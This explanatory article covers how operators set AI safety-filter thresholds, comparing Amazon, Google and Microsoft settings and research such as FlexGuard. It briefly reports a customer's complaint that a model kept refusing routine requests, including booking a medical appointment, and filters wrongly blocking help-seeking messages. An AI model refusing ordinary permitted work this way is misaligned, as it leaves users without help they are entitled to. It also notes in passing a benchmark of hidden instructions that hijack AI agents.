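# How Operators Tell an AI Safety Filter How Much Risk to Accept

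## What does an operator choose when it sets a filter's strength?

A safety filter is a program that checks the messages going into and out of an AI model and blocks or flags the ones it rates as harmful. It is usually a classifier, a model trained to sort items into categories, and it runs alongside the larger model that writes the answers. The provider is the company that supplies the model or the filter, and the operator is the company or developer that builds a product on the model. For example, a firm that turns a general-purpose model into a homework tutor for children is an operator, and the children are its users. The AI company Anthropic makes the same distinction in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave. It defines operators as the companies and individuals who access Claude through its programming interface, typically to build products.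 By accepting Anthropic's usage policies, they take on responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms. The EU AI Act's definition of "operator", in the European Commission's *Article 3*, is broader and also includes providers, importers and distributors.

Operators differ in how much risk they can accept, and many providers let them set this, commonly with an ordered label such as "low", "medium" or "high" for each category of harm. Each label corresponds to a threshold, a cut-off on the filter's scores.

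### From a score to a block

Suppose a child asks the homework tutor how soldiers died at the Somme. *Understand and configure safety settings*, Google's guide for developers who use its Gemini models, describes a filter that rates the question for each category of harm (harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content) before the model answers. If any rating meets or exceeds the threshold the operator has set for that category, the filter blocks the question and the model writes nothing. Otherwise the model drafts a reply, and the filter checks the draft the same way before the child sees it. Operators cannot turn off some protections, such as the block on child sexual abuse material.

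*Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to a free filter for text and images, shows the scores the filter gave a single frame from a war film. On a scale from 0 to 1, the frame scored 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence, and almost nothing in any other category. The filter flagged the frame for violence but not for graphic violence. The filter takes no action beyond flagging, and OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, so an operator can set its own threshold and decide what happens when an item crosses it.

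The operator's threshold determines what happens to the frame that scored 0.86. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for newcomers to machine learning, gives the example of two emails that score 0.99 and 0.51 for spam. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while 0.95 sends only the first. The lesson warns against using 0.5 by default when one kind of mistake is worse than the other or when the thing sought is rare, and both are usually true of safety filters.

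### Two errors and one dial

A filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it blocks. Its miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful messages that it lets through. The two rates have different denominators, which matters a lot when harmful messages are rare. In *Lost in Moderation*, an audit of five commercial hate speech filters, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) call the two kinds of error over-moderation, which restricts what people can say, and under-moderation, which leaves the targets of abuse unprotected.

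Together, the two rates make up the filter's operating point. They depend on the messages that arrive as well as on the threshold. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports tests of Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, on two kinds of material. On a curated set of violations, the filter caught 85% and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless items. On a benchmark of hidden instructions that try to hijack AI agents, it wrongly blocked about the same share of harmless items, 10%, but caught only 54% of the attacks. The filter had been trained mainly on harmful content, and that training carried over only partly to hijacked agents.

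Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. At a high enough threshold, the filter blocks nothing, so it makes no false positives but misses every harmful item. As the threshold falls, the filter catches more harmful items but also blocks more harmless ones, until it blocks everything. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this tradeoff, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful items caught on the vertical axis. A filter that scores at random produces a straight diagonal line. A good filter produces a curve that bows toward the top left corner, where it would catch every harmful item and block no harmless ones.

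By setting the threshold, an operator chooses a point on that curve but cannot move the curve. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to score emails for phishing and spam, then compared ways of choosing the threshold. A stricter standard for blocking cut the false positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8% but raised the miss rate from 6.2% to 12.5%. Reducing both rates on the same traffic requires a classifier that better separates harmful items from harmless ones.

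That ability to separate is discrimination: how well the scores rank harmful items above harmless ones, before anyone sets a threshold. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly drawn harmful item scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. A coin toss gets 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. Some of the results of Hartmann and colleagues, from tests run in 2024 on 50,000 online comments, show how far a filter's discrimination and its operating point can come apart:

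| Filter | AUC | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 97.4% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Perspective API | 97.2% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Google Natural Language API | 67.4% | 58.4% | 1.8% |

Amazon's filter and Perspective, a product of the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, ranked the comments almost equally well. Yet Perspective missed more than twice as much hate speech and wrongly flagged fewer than half as many harmless comments, probably mostly because of where the thresholds were set. The Google Natural Language API missed very little hate speech but flagged more than half of the harmless comments. It distinguished the two so poorly that a higher threshold would have reduced the false flags only by causing a large number of misses.

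A published discrimination figure may therefore not be enough for an operator to predict what its users will experience. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports one such figure per category, ranging from 0.95 for sexual content to 0.64 for threatening harassment. Each figure is the area under a related curve and summarizes performance across all thresholds. The document doesn't give the false positive rate or miss rate at the threshold where the filter flags content.

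### What a score of 0.7 means

A filter is calibrated when its scores match real frequencies, so that about 70% of the items it scores at 0.7 are harmful. An operator can then read the score as a probability. To measure calibration, researchers group predictions by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were right, and average the gaps. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an average gap of 4.3% for a fast filter that outputs only a label, and 1.5% after a simple rescaling of its scores.

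Good calibration does not imply good discrimination. If 0.5% of messages are harmful, a filter that gives every message a score of 0.005 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because harmful and harmless messages get the same score. Halving all of an excellent filter's scores, on the other hand, doesn't affect its discrimination, because the messages are still ranked in the same order. But a score of 0.35 now means what 0.7 used to mean, so an operator who chose a threshold of 0.7 before the change would find the filter blocking far fewer messages.

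Scores can also be too coarse to give an operator much control. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* compares the fast filter with one that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The reasoning filter gave 99.8% of items a score of zero or one, so moving the threshold between those values would change very few verdicts. When false positives were held to 1%, its ability to catch harmful items fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

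*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses "calibrated" in another sense, to describe a filter whose operating point has stayed where its builders set it, whether or not its scores match real probabilities.

### A million messages

The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful. On most products it is low, and a low base rate makes a small false positive rate more expensive than it looks. Take a product that receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 5,000 are harmful and 995,000 harmless, and two settings of the same filter:

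| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 30% |
| Harmful messages caught | 4,500 | 3,500 |
| Harmful messages missed | 500 | 1,500 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 9,950 | 995 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 31% | 78% |

The last row shows precision. At the strict setting, the filter correctly classifies about 99% of harmless messages and 90% of harmful ones, but more than two thirds of the messages it blocks are harmless, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1. If 50,000 of the million messages were harmful instead of 5,000, precision at the same setting would rise to about 83%.

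Real classifiers behave the same way. Bista and colleagues describe a security team that handles 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. A classifier that catches 90% of the phishing with a 1% false positive rate finds 450 real attacks but also sends the analysts about 500 legitimate emails. In their own experiments, a small language model trained on the task had a precision of 99.2% on a test set in which about half the emails were malicious or unwanted. When they cut that share to 2%, precision fell to 70.7%, so precision on a balanced test set is a poor estimate of precision in a product where harm is rare.

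Moving from the strict setting to the lenient one avoids wrongly blocking 8,955 harmless messages but lets through 1,000 more harmful ones, or about nine fewer wrong blocks for each extra miss. The operator of the children's tutor would probably stay strict, because a child whose question is wrongly blocked can ask it again or ask a teacher, whereas a miss means a harmful answer reaches a child. Teachers would still notice the wrong blocks. A class of thirty who each ask ten harmless questions a day would have about three wrongly blocked daily, compared with about one every three days at the lenient setting.

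The operator of a crime-fiction writing tool would lean toward a lenient setting, because the tool's users are adults at work and frequent interruptions would make it less useful for writing. An older version of Google's *Safety settings*, written for its earlier PaLM models, listed a screenplay writer among the applications that might need more room for violent, sexual and dangerous content; the current version uses video game dialogue as its example. The table's figures probably understate how many harmless messages the filter would block here. They assume ordinary traffic, whereas harmless messages on a crime-fiction tool are full of stabbings and threats, so a violence filter would presumably block a larger share of them at the same threshold.

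EPFL, the Swiss technical university, teaches its students that which error matters more depends on the application, not the model. The provider can draw the curve, but it can't tell from the curve which point a tutor or a novelist needs.

### Three things "risk tolerance" can mean

The crime-fiction operator who asks for a more tolerant filter may want a different definition of harm, not a different threshold. A murder scene in a novel depicts violence, and a good filter will be quite sure of that, as it was with the war-film frame. But the operator doesn't consider depicted violence harmful on this product. Raising the threshold above 0.86 would let the frame through, along with every other item that scored below the new threshold, including real threats the filter was less sure about. This operator needs a category that separates fiction from threats.

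An operator may instead mean how sure the filter must be before it acts, which is what a threshold on a confidence score controls. Confidence is easy to confuse with severity, which is how serious the harm would be if the classifier were right. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", but a reader might find the second sentence more severe. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports an image flagged for violence at a score of only 0.35. The developer wants to publish pictures that contain a weapon, a skull or some revealing clothing, and asks about extra logic on top of the scores. A higher cut-off would require more certainty that an image is violent or sexual, but the developer cares about how violent or sexual it is.

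Or the operator may mean how much worse one error is than the other, e.g. that one missed threat is as bad as twenty wrong blocks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats risk tolerance this way for a related decision, whether to release a model, with a regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than a needless delay. If the filter's scores are calibrated, such a ratio implies a threshold. The ratio doesn't determine what counts as an error, so harm has to be defined first.

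A single label has to represent all of this. According to Hartmann and colleagues, providers have mostly left operators to work it out themselves, and only Perspective, of the five filters, came with some guidance on setting thresholds.

### When a system can honor a request

A system can honor a request about risk if the request specifies a quantity that someone can measure and hold the system to. "Block at most 1 in 1,000 harmless messages" does this by setting a false positive rate, while "Be careful, our users are children" gives no quantity. Anyone with a sample of the product's traffic and an agreed definition of harm for labeling it can check whether the filter complies. In the example above, the lenient setting complies and the strict one does not. Holding a system to the figure also requires a rule for what counts as a breach. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under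 Backbone Updates* counts a filter as damaged if an update to the underlying model at least doubles its false positives or cuts them to half or less, since such a drop may mean the filter has stopped catching harmful messages.

A word can meet this standard if somebody attaches a number to it. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) presents a classifier that decides whether an AI agent's next action should go ahead, wait for a person's approval or stop. It has three named operating points. "Autonomous" keeps errors of excessive caution at or below 5%, "conservative" does the same for errors of insufficient caution, and "balanced" minimizes the sum of the two. The threshold for "balanced" was 0.38 for a low-risk ticketing service, 0.50 for a database and 0.78 for a service that handles identities, where a higher threshold means more caution. The threshold therefore had to change between services for "balanced"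 to keep the same definition. These values were found on the test data itself, so the result does not show that anyone could have set them correctly in advance.

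## What do "low", "medium" and "high" control in today's filters?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three largest cloud companies, all sell safety filters with settings such as "low", "medium" and "high". The filter rates an item as low, medium or high in each category of harm, and the operator's setting determines which ratings lead to a block. Because the same words describe both the item and the setting, a "high" setting can mean blocking everything rated low or above at one company and only what is rated high at another. In SAFETY SENTRY, by contrast, each named setting stands for a rule about error rates.

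The ratings also measure different things. Amazon's measure confidence (the filter's estimate of how likely the content is to be harmful), while Microsoft's measure severity (how serious the harm is). Google's measure one or both, depending on which interface the operator uses.

### Amazon Bedrock

Guardrails is the set of filters in Amazon Bedrock, a service that lets operators build on models from several companies. Amazon's guide *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a filter that assigns every prompt and response a confidence level of none, low, medium or high in each of six categories. A single statement might get high confidence for hate, medium for violence, low for insults and none for sexual content.

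The operator then chooses a filter strength for each category. At Low strength, the filter blocks only items with high confidence. At Medium, it also blocks items with medium confidence. At High, it also blocks items with low confidence, so only items with a confidence of none get through. A stronger setting therefore means the filter needs less confidence to block an item.

AWS says a stronger setting filters more harmful content, but the extra items it blocks are the ones the filter is least confident are harmful. If the confidence levels correspond even roughly to probabilities, most low-confidence items are harmless, and moving from Medium to High would add more wrong blocks than right ones. AWS's guide gives no probabilities for the levels, so an operator has to check its own traffic to see whether this happens.

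According to AWS's technical reference for these filters, *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*, an operator can have a filter report what it detects without blocking anything. The operator also sets separate strengths for prompts and responses. A homework tutor that helps children write about bullying might use Low strength for insults in prompts, because pupils will quote what others called them, and High for the model's replies.

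### Google's Gemini filters

Google offers its Gemini models through a developer service and through Google Cloud. In the developer service, Google blocks content according to the probability that it is unsafe and ignores severity. Google AI Studio, a web tool for trying out the models, labels the settings "Block few", "Block some" and "Block most". In code, the same three settings are `block_only_high`, `block_medium_and_above` and `block_low_and_above`. "High" refers to the content's rated probability of being unsafe, so `block_only_high` is the most lenient setting of the three. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the filters are off by default.

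Google's *Safety and content filters* describes two scores for each category in the Google Cloud version, one for probability and one for severity. Both range from 0 to 1, and the filter sorts them into negligible, low, medium and high. An operator who configures the filter in code can choose between two methods. PROBABILITY compares only the probability rating with the threshold. SEVERITY, the default, uses both ratings and blocks an item if either one reaches the threshold. The Google Cloud console, the web interface for the same filter, uses only probability.

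Because either rating is enough to block an item, the SEVERITY method blocks everything that PROBABILITY would block at the same threshold, plus items that are unlikely to be harmful but would be severe if they were. A scene in a crime novel where one character threatens another might get a high probability of harassment but a low severity, and the filter would still block it, even at BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH. An operator who wants to block only content that is both likely to be harmful and severe has to write that rule itself. The BLOCK_NONE setting makes this possible by returning the scores without blocking, but Google restricts who can use it.

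Google is also inconsistent about how much BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH blocks. Its guide says this setting "blocks the least", but also says that using it for dangerous content will block most of what the filter classifies as dangerous. Both statements could be true if most dangerous content gets a high rating, but the guide gives no figures on this.

### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building on AI models, grades content on four levels of severity. Safe content may mention violence or sex in a neutral setting, such as a history lesson. Low covers mild material, including mild depictions in fiction. Medium covers graphic depictions, bullying and content that promotes harmful acts. High covers extremist content, explicit depictions and the endorsement of serious harm. Each category has its own detailed definitions of these levels.

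The operator sets a severity threshold for each category, and the filter blocks content at that level or above. A Low threshold blocks content rated low, medium or high; a Medium threshold blocks medium and high; and a High threshold blocks only high. Content rated safe always passes. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* gives Medium as the default for prompts and responses. Any operator can change the threshold, but turning the filter off requires Microsoft's approval.

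A severity setting suits the crime-fiction operator better than a confidence setting. Microsoft's low level for violence includes fictional scenes that depict violence without glorifying it, so a filter with a Medium threshold should let many murder scenes through, even when it classifies them as violent with high confidence.

A severity level doesn't indicate how certain the rating is. For these categories, Microsoft returns the level and whether the filter blocked the item, so an operator can't distinguish a high-confidence "high" from a poor guess. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), Lee, a developer at LG Electronics, reported that the filter had blocked a Korean request for the latest IT news as high-severity violence. A confidence score might have shown that the rating was uncertain.

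Foundry's web portal labels its settings by how much they block rather than by the severity at which blocking starts. *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters* (Mujtaba, 2026), a customer's post on Microsoft's help forum, describes the "Lowest blocking" setting as "High severity only". *Microsoft Foundry Content Safety & Guardrails*, a guide hosted outside Microsoft's site, lists all three portal labels and describes "High blocking" as stopping low, medium and high severity. So a High threshold, which blocks only high-severity content, is at the opposite end of the scale from "High blocking".

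The table lines up the settings that block the same ratings:

| Ratings blocked | Amazon strength | Google setting in code | Google label | Microsoft severity threshold | Microsoft portal label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High only | Low | BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH | Block few | High | Lowest blocking |
| Medium and high | Medium | BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE | Block some | Medium | Medium blocking |
| Low, medium and high | High | BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE | Block most | Low | High blocking |

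Settings in the same row are not equivalent in practice, because Amazon rates confidence, Microsoft rates severity, and each company's classifier has its own cut-offs.

### One "medium" item at three "high" settings

A sample request in Google's guide can serve as a test case. The user asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark, and the operator's instruction to the model is "Be as mean as possible." In one sample result, the filter rated the reply medium for harassment in both probability (0.72) and severity (0.31). Suppose Amazon's and Microsoft's filters also rated it medium in their nearest categories.

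Amazon's filter blocks the reply at High strength, because that setting blocks anything flagged with low confidence or higher. Google's filter allows it at BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH under either method, because neither rating is high. Microsoft's filter allows it at a High severity threshold but blocks it at the portal's "High blocking" setting.

An operator who moved the children's tutor from Amazon to Google and kept the word "high" would therefore go from the strictest setting to the most lenient one that still blocks anything. The operator might not notice until a child saw something the old filter would have blocked, because ordinary homework questions would still pass and the new filter would still block the content it rated most likely to be harmful.

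### One Google rating with two outcomes

The outcome can also differ within a single company's product. In another sample from Google's guide, the filter gave a reply a hate speech probability of 0.11 (negligible) and a severity of 0.28 (low). It blocked the reply because it also rated it 95% likely to be dangerous content. If the hate speech rating had been the only one at issue, and the operator had chosen to block everything rated low or above, the filter would have blocked the reply if that setting applied to severity, but not if it applied to probability.

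If the operator made that choice in code, with BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE and the default SEVERITY method, the filter would block the reply because its severity reaches low. If the operator chose "Block most" in the console, the filter would check only the probability and let the reply through, even though the scores and the chosen level are the same. A team that tried out its settings in the console and then copied them into code could find its product blocking replies that had passed in testing.

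Google's documents are also inconsistent about which method is the default. *SafetySetting*, a technical reference that Google no longer updates, gives probability as the default, in which case the reply would pass in code too. In June 2026, Google listed PROBABILITY as the default only for models older than Gemini 1.5, so the reference may describe the older behavior. An operator can avoid the uncertainty by specifying the method.

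In the samples, Google's filter labels a severity of 0.28 as low and one of 0.31 as medium. If the cut-offs are the same in every category, "medium" severity starts less than a third of the way up the scale. An operator who assumed that "medium" meant around 0.5 would expect the filter to block less than it does.

### Microsoft's contradictory instructions

Microsoft's documentation contradicts itself about which end of its scale is strict. In June 2026, its guide to harm categories described the Low threshold as flagging "content at low severity and higher" and, in the same table cell, labeled it the "least restrictive setting". It described High as flagging "only the most severe content" and labeled it the "most restrictive setting". The descriptions and the labels can't both be right, because a filter that flags everything from low severity up is more restrictive than one that flags only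 the most severe content.

Microsoft's overview of the same filters repeated the error, and its troubleshooting advice listed "High blocking" as a possible reason the filter blocks legitimate content. In one of the overview's examples, a model's violence setting is High, the agent built on it is set to Low, and the agent's setting takes precedence. The agent is stricter than its model according to the description of what each level flags, but more lenient according to the remarks about restrictiveness.

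Microsoft makes the same mistake in its instructions for configuring the filters. Under the heading "Start restrictive, then relax", it tells operators to begin with higher severity thresholds and adjust them downward. Because a higher severity threshold blocks less content, an operator who followed this advice would start with a lenient filter and tighten it.

Other Microsoft documents correctly describe "low" as the stricter setting. *Configure content filters*, written for the older version of the portal, calls filtering at low, medium and high severity the strictest configuration. *Enum "AOAI Policy Harms Severity"*, a reference for Microsoft's Business Central software, describes Low as having the "strictest policy controls" and recommends it. In the AI features built into Windows, operators set the highest severity they will allow, so "low" is stricter than the default of "medium".

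Someone probably combined two correct descriptions. The account of what each threshold flags fits a severity threshold, while the remarks about restrictiveness fit the portal's blocking labels. Operators can't easily see this, and Microsoft's own staff seem to have had trouble with it. Kumar (2025) reported in September 2025, in *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI*, that the documentation and the portal gave opposite instructions for allowing more severe content. Kumar spent four hours with Microsoft's support team, which advised choosing high, but that setting made the filter block more. Kumar went back to low and concluded that the portal was right and the documentation was out of date.

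This is one customer's trial, without counts of what the filter blocked, but the result is consistent with the portal's labels. Nine months later, in June 2026, the documentation was still contradictory.

The confusion also affects ordinary support advice. When a user named Mujtaba complained that a model kept refusing routine requests, such as booking a medical appointment, a Microsoft moderator suggested a new filter "with lowest threshold". If that meant the lowest severity threshold, the filter would have been the strictest available. The moderator presumably meant the least blocking.

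An operator can test what a setting of High means with one item that the filter rates medium. Microsoft's filter can report an item's severity as well as whether it blocked the item. If High blocks the medium item, the label refers to the amount of blocking. If the item passes, the label refers to a severity threshold. A mild or extreme item is less useful because the filter might rate the mild item safe and pass it under either meaning, and it would block the extreme item under both.

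### Can a confidence threshold stand in for severity?

Operators who use Amazon's filter or Gemini's developer service can adjust only the level of confidence required to block content as harmful. Many of them probably want to adjust how serious the content must be. Whether they can use the confidence setting for this depends on how closely the filter's confidence correlates with seriousness.

Any threshold high enough to let the war-film frame through would also let through a real threat that scored lower. A confidence threshold can substitute for a severity threshold only to the extent that more severe content is also more obvious.

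Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, tested this on a range of filters. The researchers, from ByteDance and the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, built a benchmark called FlexBench with 4,000 English items drawn from public test sets. Half are prompts, and half are prompts paired with a model's response. Each item belongs to one of five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. The researchers then drew the line between safe and unsafe in three places:

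- Under the strict rule, only benign items are safe.
- Under the moderate rule, benign and low items are safe.
- Under the loose rule, only high and extreme items are unsafe.

An item of moderate severity is thus unsafe under two of the rules and safe under the third, and a good filter should label it accordingly. A language model proposed a severity tier for each item, and human annotators checked and corrected the labels in two rounds, with a senior annotator settling disagreements. The model and the humans agreed on 70% of prompts and 63% of responses, so the boundaries between tiers leave a lot of room for judgment.

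Most of the existing filters answer only "safe" or "unsafe". They are language models, however, and before writing either word they give each one a raw score, *z*. Ding and colleagues turned the two scores into a probability that the item is unsafe:

*p* = exp(*z*_unsafe) / (exp(*z*_unsafe) + exp(*z*_safe))

They then chose a separate threshold on *p* for each rule, using a separate set of labeled items. This is the same adjustment that an operator makes with a confidence setting, but with the benefit of labeled examples for each rule. Their measure of success was F1, which combines precision (*P*, the share of blocks that are right) with recall (*R*, the share of harmful items caught) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A filter needs both to score well. The results for prompts were as follows, with a row added for a filter that blocks everything:

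| Filter | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| BingoGuard | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5, with the rule in its instructions | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

Qwen3Guard, an open filter from Alibaba, fell from 83.0 under the strict rule to 67.1 under the loose one, a 19.2% drop, even though it had a threshold tuned for each rule. On responses, it did worst under the strict rule, scoring 69.2, which is 14.8% below its 81.2 under the moderate rule. Blocking every response would have scored 66.7 under the strict rule, so Qwen3Guard could barely separate mildly harmful responses from benign ones.

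The drops on prompts overstate the problem, because F1 falls as harmful items become rarer, and their share falls from 50% under the strict rule to 37.5% under the moderate rule and 25% under the loose rule. If a filter caught 85% of harmful items and wrongly blocked 20% of harmless ones under all three rules, its F1 would still fall from 82.9 to 77.9 to 69.4. Qwen3Guard's scores on prompts are only slightly worse than these, so most of its 19.2% drop could come from the change in the share of harmful items.

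Comparing filters under the same rule avoids this difficulty because they are all tested on the same items. On prompts, FlexGuard, which Ding and colleagues built to grade severity, beat Qwen3Guard by only one point under the strict rule but by 11 points under the loose one. Qwen3Guard separated benign prompts from the rest about as well as FlexGuard did, but it was much worse at separating moderately harmful prompts from gravely harmful ones, which is what an operator needs from a looser setting.

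Confidence does carry some information about severity. Without tuning, Qwen3Guard's built-in strict mode scored 54.8 on prompts under the loose rule. Tuning the threshold raised this to 67.1, just over halfway to FlexGuard's 78.3. An operator who loosens a confidence threshold to allow milder content will get part of the intended effect, but will also let through some severe content that the filter was unsure about.

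Tuning sometimes lowered a filter's score. Under the moderate rule, WildGuard's score on responses fell from 77.5 with its ordinary verdicts to 54.5 with its tuned threshold, the same score it would have received for blocking everything. BingoGuard's score on prompts fell from 79.1 to 72.5. The comparison may therefore make the existing filters look worse than they are, and an operator with few labeled examples could make similar tuning mistakes.

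### A filter that scores severity

FlexGuard gives each item a category and a risk score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meant to indicate more severe harm. The operator sets a threshold on that score. The scale has five 20-point bands that match the severity tiers, so the strict, moderate and loose rules correspond to thresholds of 20, 40 and 60.

To train FlexGuard, Ding and colleagues needed severity scores for many thousands of items, but most public datasets label items only as safe or unsafe. They had Doubao-1.6-Pro, a ByteDance model, score each item against written criteria. They then rescaled the scores to agree with the original labels, so that safe items fell between 0 and 40 and unsafe items between 40 and 100. An item that Doubao scored 70, for example, ended up at 28 if the dataset labeled it safe and 82 if unsafe. FlexGuard first learned to imitate these scores and the reasoning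 behind them. A second stage of training rewarded it for naming the right category and getting close to the right score.

The fixed thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 worked almost as well as tuned ones. On prompts, FlexGuard's F1 averaged 80.3 across the three rules with the fixed thresholds and 81.8 with the tuned ones. An operator without labeled examples can therefore use a published number with a written definition for "strict". FlexGuard's scores still varied with the rule, and its F1 on prompts fell by 7%, from 84.0 to 78.3, even with tuned thresholds. That drop is smaller than the one the changing mix alone would cause in the example above.

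The researchers also trained simpler versions to find out which part of the method helped. A version trained only on safe and unsafe labels, with its confidence threshold tuned for each rule, averaged 64.3 on prompts. Another learned to give scores from 0 to 100, but its training scores were drawn at random, mostly low for safe items and mostly high for unsafe ones. It averaged 64.6, so a finer scale barely helped without information about severity. A version trained on the rescaled severity scores, without the second stage, averaged 77.9.

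This is the most direct evidence that severity has to be in the training data and that a threshold can't add it afterward. The size of the gain is less certain. Qwen3Guard, also trained without FlexBench's tiers, averaged 75.1 on the same prompts, so the researchers' own safe-or-unsafe version was probably a weak baseline.

A filter that grades severity won't necessarily follow an operator's line, either. BingoGuard predicts severity levels, but its score on prompts fell from 81.8 to 68.3, a drop similar to Qwen3Guard's. One possible reason is that its levels don't match FlexBench's tiers. Operators who use Microsoft's filter face the same limitation. They can choose among Microsoft's levels, but no setting will produce a line that falls in the middle of one.

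FlexGuard had an advantage in this test because the criteria that guided its training scores also defined the test's tiers. On the usual public benchmarks, which use a single fixed line between safe and unsafe, it averaged 84.0 on prompts, level with Qwen3Guard's loose mode and slightly behind BingoGuard at 84.4. On responses it led by less than a point. Its strength is therefore in adapting when that line changes, at least when the line follows ByteDance's definitions. Ding and colleagues tested only English and advise operators to recalibrate the thresholds for their own policies.

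The paper also has some reporting errors. It gives FlexGuard's lead over GPT-5 on responses as 9.64%, but the scores in its results table, 80.3 and 77.4, make it 3.7%. For one of the simpler versions, the average score on prompts is lower than the worst score, which is impossible. Neither error affects the comparison with Qwen3Guard.

An operator can tell from a threshold of 60 on FlexGuard's scale which kinds of content the filter should stop, but not how often it will make mistakes. F1 combines the two kinds of error into one number, so a score of 78.3 under the loose rule is compatible with many different false positive rates. If a quarter of the items were harmful, a filter that caught 70% of them and wrongly blocked about 3% of harmless items would score roughly 78, and so would one that caught 90% and wrongly blocked about 13%. On the product with 995,000 harmless messages, the second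 filter would wrongly block about 100,000 more messages than the first.

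## Does "high" mean the same for every kind of harm?

Operators set a filter's strength separately for each category of harm, and many will pick the same setting for all of them. Microsoft's filter, for example, defaults to Medium for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. But the same setting leads to different error rates in different categories, for three reasons. Providers define severity separately for each category. Some harms are harder to distinguish from harmless text. And a filter scores some kinds of content higher than others, so the same threshold is stricter for that content.

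### Four definitions of "low" and "medium"

Microsoft publishes a written definition of each severity level in each category. Some of what the two middle levels cover in text:

| Category | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | Stereotypes and prejudice; slurs quoted in research or dictionaries; praise or defense of identity groups | Insults, bullying and dehumanization; Holocaust denial |
| Sexual | Sex scenes in fiction; medical diagnoses; personal accounts of sexual problems and trauma | Explicit descriptions of arousal; advertisements for sex toys |
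| Violence | Violent scenes in fiction that don't glorify violence; personal experiences of violence | Neutral references to genocide and mass shootings; instructions for violent acts |
| Self-harm | Fictional characters planning suicide; personal experiences, including seeking professional help | Mockery of victims; wishes and personal experiences of self-harm or suicide; instructions for self-harm |

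A neutral account of the Holocaust counts as medium violence, as does advice on how to kill a stranger without getting caught. Denying that the Holocaust happened counts as medium hate. If the filter follows these definitions, its default settings will let a homework tutor answer a child's question about the Somme, because violent terms in a history lesson normally count as safe, but will block a question about the Holocaust.

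The problem is most serious in the self-harm category. Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm is a message from someone struggling with self-loathing and thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide, which ends, "Please can someone give me any useful advice?" The strictest setting blocks everything rated low or above, so it would block this message. In the hate category, the same setting would block Microsoft's low-severity example, "I hate you! You are so stupid." An operator who chose the strictest setting in every category because its users are children would block playground insults, but would also block children's requests for help.

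Moving self-harm to the default setting might not fix this. The low level covers "personal experiences related to self-harm", while the medium level covers wishes and personal experiences "about self-harm/suicide". A child's message saying she has thought about hurting herself could fit either definition, and the default setting would block it if it were rated medium. OpenAI avoids part of the problem by putting statements by people who say they are harming themselves or intend to in one category, and content that encourages or explains self-harm in another. An operator can show a helpline number for the first and block the second.

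Microsoft's hate definitions have a similar flaw. The low level includes "positive characterization or protection" of identity groups, yet Microsoft's example of safe text says that the police should not kill or mistreat Black people because of their skin color, which is surely protective. For images, the examples of low-severity hate include material from the "No Hate Speech" movement. At the strictest setting, the filter could block a school's own anti-racism posters.

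These definitions also determine what counts as an error. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tests models against several written rules. Under one of them, blocking a request that merely mentions a harmful procedure counts as a false positive, although the paper acknowledges that many real products might reasonably block it. False positive rates for violence and self-harm are therefore measured against different rules, and equal rates would not mean that the filter was equally strict about both.

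### Are some harms harder to detect?

OpenAI's figures for its moderation model suggest that they are. The company reports one figure for each of 13 categories, all for text. The narrower categories appear here next to the broad ones they belong to:

| Broad category | Figure | Narrower category | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.950 | Involving minors | 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic | 0.822 |
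| Self-harm | 0.841 | Intent | 0.826 |
| | | Instructions | 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening | 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening | 0.711 |
| Illicit acts | 0.747 | Violent | 0.725 |

Each figure is the area under a precision-recall curve. To draw the curve, a tester lowers the threshold in steps and plots precision against recall at each one. A perfect filter has an area of 1. A filter that scores items at random has an area roughly equal to the share of test items that are harmful, so about 0.5 if half the items are harmful and 0.05 if one in twenty is.

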